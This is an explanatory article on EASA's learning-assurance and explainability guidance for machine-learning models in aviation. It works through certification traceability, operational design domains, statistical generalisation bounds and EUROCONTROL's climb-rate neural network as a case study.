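# Learning assurance in aviation and the setting of explainability requirements for whole models and single outputs

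## Why aircraft software rules do not fit trained models

Learning assurance is a set of planned activities that a developer uses to show an aviation authority that a machine-learning model does its job within stated operating conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) presents it as an extension of the existing methods for aircraft software. Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, pairs it with explainability, the ability to tell people how a model arrives at its results. EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability because it considers explanations impractical without confidence in the model's behaviour. The agency describes the paper as a first set of objectives, ahead of formal rules.

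### How an authority approves a function

Approval of an aircraft system starts from a written statement of its intended function. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, roughly summarizes the European requirement: the system should perform its intended function safely under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions.

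The applicant then works out what would happen if the function failed. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ranks failures by severity and sets a tolerable frequency for each class. The letters in the last column are development assurance levels, which set how rigorous the development has to be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most on the order of | Assurance level |
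| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out or break, but a mistake in a specification or program is present from the first flight and appears whenever certain inputs occur. Engineers used to find such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively and inspecting it directly. The FAA still accepts this for simple equipment, but a complex system has too many possible states to list or would need too many tests to run. Developers of complex systems therefore use development assurance, a set of planned,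 systematic actions that justify adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The authority expects more rigour when the possible consequences of a malfunction are worse.

For software, the usual method is an industry standard, DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) accepts the standard as one way of showing compliance, though not the only one. An applicant who chooses it has to satisfy every objective for the software's level.

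In an invented example, an altitude alert must sound a tone when the aircraft has been more than 200 feet from the altitude the crew selected for more than two seconds. A programmer writes a few lines of code that subtract one altitude from the other, compare the difference with 200 feet, run a timer and sound the tone. Testers try differences of 190 and 210 feet, durations of one and three seconds, and a failed altitude sensor, then file the results. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), DO-178C requires the developer to be able to trace a requirement like this to the lines of code that implement it, to the tests of those lines and to the results of those tests.

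Reviewers also trace the code back to the requirements. If a reviewer found a line that muted the tone below 1,000 feet, and no requirement covered it, the developer would have to justify the line or remove it. A few tests also provide a lot of assurance here, because anyone who reads the code can see that the same comparison handles 210 feet and 2,100 feet.

### Where a trained model breaks the chain

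An airline might want the warning earlier, before the aircraft overshoots its altitude. Whether it will overshoot depends on vertical speed, the height still to climb, weight, autopilot mode and perhaps wind, and nobody has written a rule for how these combine. Engineers could instead fit a model to recorded flights.

EASA defines a model as a function with adjustable parameters that maps inputs to outputs. Training sets the parameters. In supervised learning, the most common kind, each example is labelled with the right answer. Let xᵢ be the readings from flight i, and let uᵢ be 1 if that aircraft overshot and 0 if it did not. A training algorithm searches for parameters θ that bring the model's output h_θ(xᵢ) close to uᵢ across the whole data set, using a cost function to measure the difference. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper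 by specialists from the aircraft, rail and car industries, states that data determine the behaviour of a trained algorithm, whereas instructions determine that of a classical one.

The aircraft still runs code that multiplies, adds and repeats, and a developer can trace that code to a requirement to perform those operations. But the same code with other parameters would recognise runways or predict fuel consumption. The parameters θ make it an overshoot warning, and a developer can't trace an individual entry in θ, such as 0.37, to a requirement for that value.

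Durand and colleagues give three reasons why better documentation would not restore traceability to requirements. A model often has millions of parameters and uses different subsets of them for different inputs, so an engineer cannot isolate the effect of any one parameter on the result. Unlike the parameters of a conventional navigation filter, these values do not derive from physics or requirements, so tracing a parameter would also mean tracing the training data to the requirements. Finally, some models build intermediate representations of the data that have no evident meaning to a reader.

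Sometimes the problem starts earlier, with the requirement itself. Vidot and colleagues give the example of runway detection, where no text or conventional model can describe every way a runway may look through every camera, in every light and weather. Developers therefore supply images, perhaps millions of them, to complete the specification. The authority must then judge whether those images properly represent the conditions of flight.

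The backward check is also less effective. In the coded alert, a reviewer could find the line that caused the unwanted muting. If nearly all the recorded overshoots came from a few airports, training might produce a model that seldom warns anywhere else, and there would be no such line to find. Vidot and colleagues name biased or mislabelled data and an inadequate learning process among the causes of such unintended behaviour, and they consider the usual development activities unable to measure or prevent it. They see the gap in the standards that applicants use to show compliance, and they do not expect the regulation itself to change, at least for models whose training ends before installation.

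A model can also be wrong even if nobody made a mistake in developing it. Delseny and colleagues identify three sources of error. The chosen family of functions may not include one that matches the real relationship. The training data are only a sample, so the function that fits them best may not be the one that best fits the world. The search for θ may also end before it finds the best available fit. These errors are inherent in learning from data, whereas development assurance was developed around mistakes that someone could find and correct.

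### What a passed test is worth

Testing a trained model on new flights does not solve this problem, because a correct answer at 210 feet does not show that the answer at 211 feet is also correct. Durand and colleagues count local instability, in which a small change in the input produces a large change in the output, as a major way that trained models fail. Such failures do not come from randomness during operation. Training usually involves randomness, but once the parameters are fixed, models of the kind they consider always return the same output for the same input.

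Tests do support a statistical claim. Let r be the model's true error over everything it could meet, which nobody can compute, and r̂ its measured error on a sample S. Statistical learning theory offers bounds of the following form, which Vidot and colleagues reproduce:

Pr( |r − r̂| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The measured error lies within ε of the true error with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin ε depends on the model's complexity, the number of examples in S and the chosen δ. For a large network and a small δ, ε can easily be too wide to be useful.

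The number of tests required is large even when calculated without learning theory. In an illustrative hazard analysis, Durand and colleagues class a failure to detect the runway as major and allow it once in 10,000 approaches. By ordinary statistics, an applicant would need about 30,000 independent approaches without failure to support that figure with 95% confidence. For a hazardous failure, which they allow once in ten million approaches, the number is about 30 million. Both results hold only if the test approaches resemble real operations in kind and proportion. They also concern the average across approaches, so the model could still fail every time on one particular runway at dusk.

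### What the authority asks for instead

If requirements no longer lead to lines of code, the applicant needs another way to state what the model should do and where. EASA first draws a boundary around the trained part. Everything inside the boundary forms an AI/ML constituent, a set of hardware or software items that together support one function of a subsystem, at least one of which contains a model. In the invented example, the constituent would include the overshoot model, the conventional code that first cleans the sensor readings and the code that turns the model's output into a tone. Existing standards still apply to everything outside the boundary.

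The next element is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the constituent is designed to work. EASA wants the applicant to describe these as named parameters, each with a range and a distribution, and to state any dependence between them. For the overshoot model, the applicant might list vertical speeds up to 6,000 feet per minute, say how often each speed occurs, and record that the highest speeds occur only at low weight. If the applicant leaves out a relevant parameter, some data may fall inside the ODD as written that would have fallen outside it had the parameter been included. EASA calls such data a novelty. For example, data from severe turbulence would be a novelty if the applicant had not listed turbulence as a parameter.

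The rest of the argument depends mainly on two properties, generalisation and robustness. Generalisation is the ability to perform well on unseen data, which EASA's definition assumes comes from the same distribution as the training data. Robustness is broader, since it means maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions. These include edge cases, where one parameter of the operational design domain takes a rare value, corner cases, where at least two do so together, and inputs that an attacker has altered to mislead the model. A model may generalise well and still lack robustness, because rare conditions hardly affect its average performance.

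EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that justify adequate confidence that developers have identified and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, and that the constituent meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises sufficiently and is sufficiently robust. The definition's wording closely follows that of development assurance. The main change is that people must now look for errors in the data and the training as well as in the requirements, design and code.

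### Explaining the model and explaining an output

Conventional software never needed a separate discipline of explanation because, as Vidot and colleagues observe, requirements and the tracing between them already account for each line of code. Trained models lack that account, so something else has to provide at least part of it. EASA defines explainability as the capability to provide people with understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. An explanation is one piece of such information.

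A global explanation describes how a model behaves as a whole. An engineer might learn from a global explanation of the overshoot model that vertical speed and remaining height drive most warnings, that weight matters little, and that a faster climb never lowers the predicted risk. A local explanation gives the reason for one output, for example that a warning sounded because the aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute with 600 feet to go. EASA expects global explanations to serve mainly the people who develop, approve or investigate a system. Local explanations may be useful to everybody, including people with no knowledge of machine learning.

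EASA names four groups who need explanations:

- developers, such as software engineers and data scientists, who look for errors, bias and the limits of the model;
- the authorities that approve systems;
- people who work with the system in operation, such as pilots and air traffic controllers;
- people who analyse afterwards what the system did, such as maintenance staff and accident investigators.

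Developers, authorities and investigators want detailed insight into the system's inner workings, and EASA groups their needs under development and post-operational explainability. Pilots and controllers want to understand and anticipate what the system does while they work with it, which EASA calls operational explainability. An explanation that takes an investigator weeks to study would be useless to a pilot who will reach the selected altitude in twelve seconds.

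Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, argue that insight into a model's inner layers is useful for debugging and for analysis after an accident but unnecessary for certification. They would treat the model as a black box, much as engineers qualify hardware, and judge its performance over the whole ODD on test data that the developers have never seen. They add that there are too many architectures, changing too fast, to certify each one, and that allowing only interpretable models would reduce performance and lose the safety gains that come with it.

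This position may be enough for a well-bounded function. In their landing example, the model does not operate the controls, and conventional software limits and monitors its output. The weakness is that if the applicant has left a condition that matters out of the ODD, the test data probably omit it too, and a good score will not reveal the gap. An explanation may sometimes reveal it, for instance by showing that the overshoot model relies on which airport the aircraft is near. EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, but concedes that applicants may not always be able to explain how a model works. In that case, it asks them to address the remaining risk by other means.

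### EASA's three levels of AI

How much a user needs from an explanation depends partly on whether a person or the system makes the decisions. EASA sorts applications into three levels. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it from a distance or is not involved. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

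These levels are separate from the assurance levels, which depend on how severe a failure would be. EASA also uses the assurance levels to limit where it will accept trained models for now. The overshoot model belongs to Level 1 as long as it only sounds a tone and the pilot levels off. If engineers connected it to the autopilot so that it slowed the climb by itself and the pilot could overrule it, the application would move to Level 2, even though the model's parameters would be the same.

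## Learning assurance step by step: predicting climb and descent rates

The overshoot warning was a made-up example, but EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that manages air traffic flow over Europe, has taken a real model through most of the steps of learning assurance. The model predicts how fast an aircraft will climb or descend. EASA describes the work in an annex to its concept paper.

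When an airline files a flight plan, EUROCONTROL's software calculates a 4D trajectory, which gives the aircraft's expected position in three dimensions at each moment of the flight. Flow managers use these trajectories to find parts of the airspace where too many aircraft would arrive at once. The software recalculates the trajectory when, for example, the airline reports a delay or radar shows the aircraft off its predicted path.

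Each calculation needs a climb rate. Suppose the software predicts 1,500 feet per minute and the aircraft climbs at 2,500. After 10,000 feet of climb, the aircraft is more than two and a half minutes ahead of its predicted trajectory and enters the airspace above earlier than planned. The existing software takes its rates from BADA, a database of standard aircraft performance. EUROCONTROL developed a neural network to provide these rates instead. The application belongs to Level 1A, the lower half of Level 1, because the network only makes one piece of information more accurate and does not suggest actions.

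### What the definition asks for

EASA's definition of learning assurance requires evidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". Because this covers the process, a good test score is not enough by itself. The applicant also has to show how people collected and labelled the data and kept the test data out of training. The definition also requires a specified level of performance, so somebody has to set a number that the model must reach. It does not specify how much generalisation or robustness is sufficient, and EASA expects the applicant to set measures and acceptable levels for each use.

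The assurance level determines how much confidence is adequate. Air traffic software has its own scale, from SWAL 1, the most demanding, to SWAL 4. For now, EASA accepts supervised learning only at SWAL 3 and 4, or at levels C and D in aircraft, partly because nobody yet knows how to show compliance with some objectives at the higher levels. EUROCONTROL's network falls under SWAL 4.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from system requirements to design and code, and the right side runs up through tests of the code, the components and the whole system. EASA draws its process as a W, with a second V for data and training between the two sides. It first did so with the company Daedalean, in a study of a network that finds runways. The outer strokes remain conventional development, and EASA expects developers to repeat the inner steps many times.

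### Requirements and the operational design domain

At the first step, the applicant looks for requirements that are missing or too vague to test. EASA expects requirements on safety, security, function and data quality, and a description of the operational design domain. Experts then review whether the domain's parameters and ranges are correct and complete. The evidence consists of the requirements, the domain description and the record of the review. The domain may be narrower than the whole system's operating conditions, but then something other than the model has to handle the rest.

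EUROCONTROL derived 18 requirements. Thirteen came from asking how the new component could fail and how that would affect the service. Several of these would apply to any unreliable component. The trajectory software must check each prediction against set criteria, have another way to calculate the rate (such as the BADA table), and raise an alarm if the network responds too slowly.

The other five requirements came from what the service needs when nothing fails. One is that the network handle up to 100 requests per second. EUROCONTROL roughly estimates that its systems calculate 300 million trajectories a day, or about 3,500 per second. If each one needed a prediction, the service would need at least 35 copies of the network running in parallel. The architecture allows several copies.

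The requirements on accuracy are weaker. One asks for "correct generalisation capabilities", which the team should verify with real flight plans. None sets a maximum acceptable error in feet per minute, so a tester who measured an average error of 200 feet per minute could not tell whether the network had passed.

EUROCONTROL also lists the network's inputs without giving ranges or distributions for the domain. The final list for climbs has ten inputs: the airline, the aircraft's type and registration, the day of the year, the latitude and longitude of both airports, the altitude band, and the climb rate from the existing calculation. It omits weight and weather, although a heavy aircraft climbs more slowly, especially on a hot day. The team had prepared inputs from weather forecasts, but the final list doesn't include them. The destination may partly stand in for weight, since a longer flight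 needs more fuel. A full domain description would still have to cover weight and temperature, because they affect the correct climb rate even if the network doesn't receive them.

### Data management

Errors at this step include wrong labels, gaps in coverage and overlap between the training and test data. EASA wants the applicant to record the source of each data set and every operation performed on it, so that another engineer could reproduce the data set. The applicant should also keep the results of checks on completeness and representativeness.

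EUROCONTROL used data on nearly all flights in its area from 1 January 2018 to 30 September 2020. The team calculated climb rates from the archived positions, using linear interpolation to estimate when each aircraft crossed given altitudes. For example, if an aircraft passed 9,500 feet at 10:00:00 and 10,500 feet at 10:00:30, interpolation puts it at 10,000 feet at 10:00:15. The team then calculated the rate between two altitudes from their crossing times. The rates were very noisy, so the team smoothed them with a moving average over five values. The labels are therefore estimates too, and errors measured against them are differences from the smoothed rate rather than the true rate.

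The team then cleaned the data. It removed cruising flight and "yo-yo flights", which climb and descend several times. It also removed samples with climb rates above 1,000 feet per minute as physically unrealistic, which it says eliminated about 0.1% of 400 million samples. The 1,000 figure is probably a misprint, because airliners often climb at two or three times that rate and such a limit would have removed much more than 0.1% of the samples. An assessor would need to find out, since a filter that really worked this way would have deleted much of the behaviour that the network should learn.

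Removing yo-yo flights from the data also creates a problem if the domain still includes them, because the service may then use the network on a kind of flight that was in neither the training data nor the test data.

To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the samples in each. This becomes difficult with many inputs. If engineers divided each of the ten inputs into ten intervals, they would have ten billion boxes, and the 370 million samples left after cleaning would occupy fewer than 4% of them. Many of the empty boxes would be impossible combinations, but the engineers would have to work out which. Checking the inputs in pairs is easier, because ten inputs form 45 pairs, each with 100 boxes.

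EUROCONTROL does not report such a count. It argues that the data are complete because they cover almost three years and come from an archive that thousands of people use every day. Daily use probably exposes errors in the archive, but it does not show whether the archive contains enough flights by a rare aircraft type.

Last, the team split the data. They set aside 5% at random for testing and 20% of the remainder for validation, which means comparing candidate models during development. Five per cent of the 370 million samples is 18.5 million, although the annex gives 25 million. Either number is large, but the samples are not independent, because many come from the same flight. At 30,000 flights on a normal day, the archive holds at most about 30 million flights, so each flight supplies a dozen or more samples on average.

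If the team drew individual samples rather than whole flights, almost every flight in the test set also appeared in the training set. The network could then have learned how an aircraft climbed through one altitude band on a particular day and been tested on the next band of the same climb. EASA's rule that the two sets share no data point would not prevent this, but drawing whole flights, or better still whole weeks, would.

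### Training and the verification of learning

The main danger during training is choosing an unsuitable model. A model that is too simple misses real patterns and makes the same errors whatever data it is trained on, which statisticians call bias. A model that is too complex also fits chance patterns in its training data, so training it on another sample would give a different model, which they call variance. EASA wants applicants to estimate both and to show that they can reproduce the training. They should also keep the training curves and the validation results.

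EUROCONTROL's team started with about 40 candidate inputs and ranked them by permutation importance. This method shuffles the values of one input among the samples and measures how much worse the predictions become. The ranking, which is a global explanation, put the altitude band first for both climbs and descents, followed by the rate from the existing calculation. The flight's planned maximum altitude came third for climbs, yet it is missing from the final ten inputs, and the annex gives no reason.

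The best network had six hidden layers, with 512, 512, 256, 256, 128 and 64 neurons. With ten inputs and one output, it had roughly half a million parameters. The team trained it to minimise the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between the predicted and recorded rates.

The next step, verification of learning, should catch a model that performs well in development but poorly on new data. The applicant measures performance on the test set and analyses the training errors for systematic patterns. EASA also asks for two kinds of stability check. In one, engineers change the training data slightly, for example by replacing some points, and see whether training still gives a similar model. In the other, they add small disturbances such as sensor noise to the finished model's inputs and see whether its output changes sharply. To check robustness, they also test the model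 on rare conditions, inputs from outside the domain and inputs designed to cause errors. EASA considers mathematical proof promising here, though so far only for small regions of the input.

EUROCONTROL's evidence at this step consists mostly of plots. Some show predicted against recorded climb rates for all the test data, and the network's predictions scatter much less than BADA's. Another compares the mean squared errors of the existing calculation and the network. The plots support the claim that the network is better on average than the calculation it replaces, but they do not give a typical error for the network that an assessor could compare with a requirement.

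The team tried several cost functions and chose mean absolute error because it appeared to give the best results on the test set, which meant the test set was no longer independent of the model. The effect on the measured error is probably small, since there were millions of samples and only a few candidates, but EASA warns that changing the model after testing may make a new test set necessary.

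### Moving the model to its target computer

Engineers usually have to change a trained model before it can run in service. They remove the parts used only in training, convert the model to another format, and may use less precise arithmetic to save time or memory. Each change can alter the outputs. EASA asks the applicant to record every conversion and to show that it left the model's behaviour within stated tolerances. Conventional software standards then apply to the code.

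EUROCONTROL trained the network in the cloud using Python and delivered it as a library that runs inside the trajectory software. A separate prediction server would have been too slow because of the connection delay. The model also needs the means and standard deviations used to scale its inputs during training, and the tables that turn airlines and aircraft types into numbers. If an engineer installed tables from an older version, the network would run without an error message but treat one aircraft type as another.

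To catch such mistakes, the applicant runs the test set again on the deployed model, explains any difference from the earlier result, and tests the model on the target computer with its real interfaces. EUROCONTROL instead chose to assess the effect on the whole air traffic network, by replaying past days of traffic with the old calculation and with the new one. EASA gives these results, without a unit:

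| Day replayed | Average, old | Average, new | Reduction in average | Reduction in maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February 2020 | 544,428 | 514,225 | 5.54% | 10.71% |
| 10 August 2020 | 283,051 | 265,889 | 6.06% | 10.98% |
| 18 December 2020 | 285,194 | 272,071 | 4.60% | 8.48% |

Results improved on all three days. But the training data ran to 30 September 2020, so the network had probably trained on most of the flights from February and August. Only the December flights were certainly new to it, and they showed the smallest improvement on both measures. Three days are too few to establish a pattern, and the December day may have been harder to predict. Still, December's 4.6% is the better estimate of how the network would perform in service.

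The inner part of the W ends with a check on the checks, which EASA calls "verification of verification". People reassess the domain and confirm that the test data cover it. They also confirm that the team tested every requirement, explained every discrepancy and measured performance across all pairs of domain parameters. This can reveal a gap in the domain even if every earlier test passed. However, measuring performance across pairs can miss failures that depend on three parameters together. A model could work well for every pairing of aircraft type, airport and season, and still fail for one type at one airport in summer.

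### What EUROCONTROL left unfinished

EASA states that EUROCONTROL carried out most of the activities. This seems fair for data preparation and training, but EASA describes no verification of verification and gives no generalisation bound. It also acknowledges that robustness remains to be investigated, including how the network handles an unknown airport or aircraft type. New aircraft types are introduced regularly, so the service has to be ready for them.

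For now, the old calculation takes over if the network has problems. This works if the trajectory software detects the problem. The software can easily detect a missing or absurd answer, but a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute is plausible, so it cannot detect that the rate should have been 2,500.

The safety analysis also assumes that the network cannot give wrong predictions for several different flights in a row, because testing will reveal such design faults and the team will then improve the model. But testing may miss these faults, especially without robustness tests. A trained network gives similar answers to similar inputs, so if it is wrong about one aircraft of a new type, it may well be wrong about every aircraft of that type flying at the time.

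### How much a test set can prove

Objective LM-04 in EASA's guidance requires the applicant to provide numerical bounds on generalisation. Applying such a bound to climb-rate predictions means first defining an error, for example a prediction that differs from the recorded climb rate by more than 300 feet per minute. As before, r is the true error rate and r̂ is the measured one.

The older kind of bound uses the training data. EASA gives a version in which the gap between the two rates is, with probability at least 1 − δ, less than

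√[ (d · ln(2m/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m ]

Here m is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a pattern the family of models can fit. EUROCONTROL's network had about 280 million training samples and about 500,000 parameters. Deep networks generally have a d larger than their number of parameters, but even if d were only 500,000, the gap could be as large as 0.11 at 95% confidence. A measured error rate of 3% would then be compatible with a true rate of 14%, which is too wide a range for most purposes.

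EASA therefore points to bounds that use only the test data and do not depend on the model's complexity. The simplest comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For n independent test cases and a fixed model,

Pr( |r̂ − r| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √[ ln(2/δ) / (2n) ]

With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ε is about 0.014. If 300 of the 10,000 predictions were wrong, the measured error rate would be 3% and the true rate would lie between about 1.6% and 4.4%. Halving ε would take four times as many test cases.

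The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model must be fixed before anyone looks at the test results. If a team compared 100 models on the same 10,000 cases and kept the best, the margin would grow from 0.014 to about 0.020.
- The test cases must be independent. Twelve altitude bands from one climb do not count as twelve cases.
- They must come from the same distribution as future operations. The pandemic removed most European flights in the spring of 2020, so even a perfect sample from 2019 would have misrepresented the following year.
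- The labels must be correct, or at least close enough that they do not change which predictions count as errors.

If EUROCONTROL had 18.5 million independent test cases, the formula would give a margin of about 0.0003. The team's test set does not justify that figure, because its flights overlap with the training flights. A larger random sample from the same archive would reduce the margin further but would not correct the overlap.

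For very rare failures, Hoeffding's inequality requires more trials than necessary because it has to hold for every possible error rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most. Counting trials without a failure requires far fewer. If the true failure rate were one in 100,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials would be (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. This falls below 5% at about 300,000 trials, so a team that completed that many without a failure could claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 100,000. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15 billion trials for the same claim. If one failure occurred, the team would need about 474,000 trials in total.

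### Why the average says little about one flight

An average error rate of 1% could come entirely from one aircraft type that makes up 1% of the traffic. A flow manager would then be wrong to treat the predicted climb rate for a flight of that type as 99% reliable.

The bound also doesn't explain why a network produced a particular output. The team calculates it only from the number of test cases and the number of errors, not from the parameters or input values, so two networks could rely on completely different inputs and still have the same bound. This is why learning assurance, which EASA calls a prerequisite for explainability, cannot replace it.

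EUROCONTROL got closer to the individual case in another project in EASA's annex. Controllers have traditionally kept aircraft approaching a runway a fixed distance apart. A strong headwind slows the aircraft over the ground, so they take longer to cover that distance and fewer can land. EUROCONTROL's tool instead converts a safe time gap into a distance and marks it on the radar display. It uses trained models to predict how long the following aircraft will take to reach the runway and how much that time varies.

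The team compared the resulting gaps with those that controllers achieved in light winds under the old rules. No more than half the pairs of aircraft may fall below the old median gap, no more than 10% below the old tenth percentile, and no more than 1% below the old first percentile. The team checked these limits separately for groups defined by aircraft type, airline, runway, wind conditions and other factors. If the data show that a group meets the limits, within a small tolerance, the tool may use the trained models for that group. Otherwise, it uses a more cautious calculation without machine learning.

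For the 1% limit, a group would need about 300 independent pairs with no shortfalls to reach 95% confidence. Groups with less traffic will often fail the check for lack of data, and the tool then uses the cautious calculation. This design is better than relying on one average for everything, and it gives the operational design domain a practical role, because the software first checks whether it may use the models. However, the result is still an average over a group. For the most extreme results, EUROCONTROL requires people to investigate and understand the individual cases.

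### What the MLEAP project found

EASA's guidance leaves open many of the methods for data, generalisation and robustness, and refers applicants to a research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval). EASA (2024) reported that the project ran for two years with €1.475 million in European Union funding. The partners were the French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and Numalis, which specialises in formal methods for AI.

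The domains of the three applications differ greatly in how easy they are to describe. The easiest is that of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its networks have to reproduce existing lookup tables, which already define the inputs, and the domain is divided among 45 models. The second application finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. Its domain has to cover light and blur, and outdoor weather affects both.

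The third application turns air traffic controllers' speech into text, and its domain includes noise, speaking speed and accent. It had to work with French and Chinese accents, but of the five data sets that EASA lists, only Airbus's own 150 hours of recordings contained Chinese-accented speech. A team that used only the public recordings would have had no examples of the Chinese accent, and testing on the same recordings would not have revealed the gap.

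In *MLEAP*, the summary of the project's final report from May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. They reviewed over 80 publications and tools and tested the most suitable ones. No method isolated even some of the factors, because most had been built for other purposes. All gave imprecise information that an expert had to interpret, and the attempts with speech data produced nothing useful. The team dismissed only a few methods, however, and still considers the others worthwhile in combination.

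Their findings on generalisation suggest that a bound should not be chosen by its formula alone. Some bounds measure a model's complexity by the size of its parameters, on the assumption that models with smaller parameters generalise better. Galibert and colleagues report that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a model that looks better by the measure may do worse on new data. Common mistakes they found include unsuitable training objectives, models of the wrong complexity and poor ways of splitting data. EUROCONTROL's random split may be an example of the last.

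The project set out to assess empirical, statistical and formal methods for evaluating robustness. Galibert and colleagues recommend distinguishing disturbances by what they change. In an image, a disturbance may affect single pixels, an object, the scene or the whole scenario. For the damage detector, sensor noise would alter pixels, while moving the inspection outdoors would alter the scene. A model may tolerate the noise but fail outdoors, so a robustness result means little unless the applicant states which kind of change it covers. Linking each kind to a parameter of the operational design domain would also show which conditions nobody has tested.

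To make the data complete and representative, the team recommends that developers use the operational design domain to specify which data they need before training, then use the trained model's errors to find what the specification missed. For climb rates, they might find that the errors are concentrated on hot afternoons at a few airports, which would suggest that temperature should be added to the domain.

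## EASA's concept paper: requirements for the whole model and for single outputs

An assessor can learn from test results how often EUROCONTROL's network is wrong, but not why it predicted 1,500 feet per minute for a particular flight. EASA addresses such questions in nine objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, on explanations for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. Separate objectives cover explanations for end users such as pilots and controllers.

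The nine objectives come from Issue 02 of the concept paper, which EASA published in March 2024. Issue 01, from 2021, treated learning assurance and explainability as separate building blocks. Issue 02 groups explanations for engineers and investigators with learning assurance and moves explanations for end users to a part on human factors. EASA (2026) has since invited comments on a proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 systems and more AI techniques.

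EASA expects engineers and investigators to need explanations at every AI level, and plans to adjust the objectives mainly according to how critical the system is. These explanations therefore matter for the climb-rate network too, although EASA wants no new kind of explanation for the users of a Level 1A system.

### Why EASA puts learning assurance first

EASA argues that learning assurance is a prerequisite for confidence in a system's performance and intended behaviour. It adds, "Without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical." EASA does not give the reasoning that connects these claims, but a hypothetical mistake in the climb-rate service suggests what it is.

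Suppose an engineer installs an outdated table of aircraft codes, which makes the network treat a light, fast-climbing aircraft as a heavy one. The network predicts a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, but the aircraft climbs at 2,500. A flow manager asks why the prediction is so low and learns that the aircraft type reduced it by 900 feet per minute. This explanation is faithful, because it reflects what the network computed. It is also convincing, because heavy aircraft do climb slowly, so the flow manager may trust the wrong prediction more than before.

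An explanation describes how the model computed an output but does not check that output against the world. Anyone who acts on an output because of its explanation therefore needs separate evidence that the model is usually right. Learning assurance provides this evidence through tests on unseen data. In this example, repeating the tests on the deployed model should have exposed the wrong table.

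The stability checks in learning assurance also show whether an explanation is likely to apply to similar cases, which makes it more useful. If a difference of one foot in altitude can switch the overshoot warning on or off, the reason for one warning is little help in predicting warnings on the next flight. Learning assurance also establishes which model the explanation is about. Engineers convert a model before installing it, so an explanation computed on the trained version may not hold for the deployed one.

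All this supports a narrower conclusion than EASA's. An explanation can't justify relying on an output without other evidence about the model, but it can still be useful in practice. For example, an engineer investigating the low climb rate wants a faithful explanation of the error. If the explanation showed that the network had treated a light aircraft as a heavy one, the engineer would probably check the table of codes next.

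EASA seems to accept this elsewhere in the paper, where it says developers need explanations partly to find errors and areas of poor performance. EUROCONTROL's team also used an explanation early on, when it ranked about 40 possible inputs by importance before choosing ten.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than end users who will need explanations at any stage of the system's life, along with their roles, responsibilities and the expertise they should have. An investigator who has never trained a model may need the result in feet and seconds, while a data scientist may prefer a plot of the network's internal values.

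Under EXP-02, the applicant describes what each of these people needs. EASA expects the needs to support at least three goals. For the overshoot model, they might look like this:

- **Strengthening the link between inputs and outputs.** Engineers confirm that a faster climb raises the predicted risk, as physics suggests.
- **Detecting bias that remains in the model.** Engineers discover that the model seldom warns except near the few airports that supplied most of the recorded overshoots.
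- **Absence of unintended behaviour.** Engineers look for signs that the model suppresses warnings below 1,000 feet, which no requirement tells it to do.

Explanations are better suited to detecting a problem than to showing that none exists. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious defect. Suppose also that explanations look odd for half of all defective models and for a tenth of sound ones. After an odd explanation, the chance of a defect is

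(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%

After a normal-looking one, it is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 12%

With these invented figures, the assessor's estimate nearly triples after an odd explanation, but stays above half its original value after a reassuring one. Looking at more explanations helps only up to a point. If a reviewer examined 300 randomly chosen outputs and found nothing wrong, up to 1% of all outputs could still depend on something they should not, at 95% confidence. Even that 1% limit assumes the reviewer never overlooks a problem.

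The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) give a different list in TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, a technical specification for AI in general. In their examples, explanations can help people find out why a system made a wrong decision, check that it had good reasons for a decision, and become more confident in it. The first use applies only after something has gone wrong, so it does not depend on the model having passed its assurance. EASA's three goals do not include the last, which is probably wise for certification, since the flow manager's confidence also rose when the explanation described an error.

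### Whether the argument is circular

EASA describes the explanations in EXP-02 as necessary to support development and learning assurance, but it also considers explainability impractical without learning assurance. A table of "learning assurance objectives" elsewhere in the paper includes EXP-01 to EXP-09. An applicant could never start if explainability and learning assurance each had to be complete before the other began.

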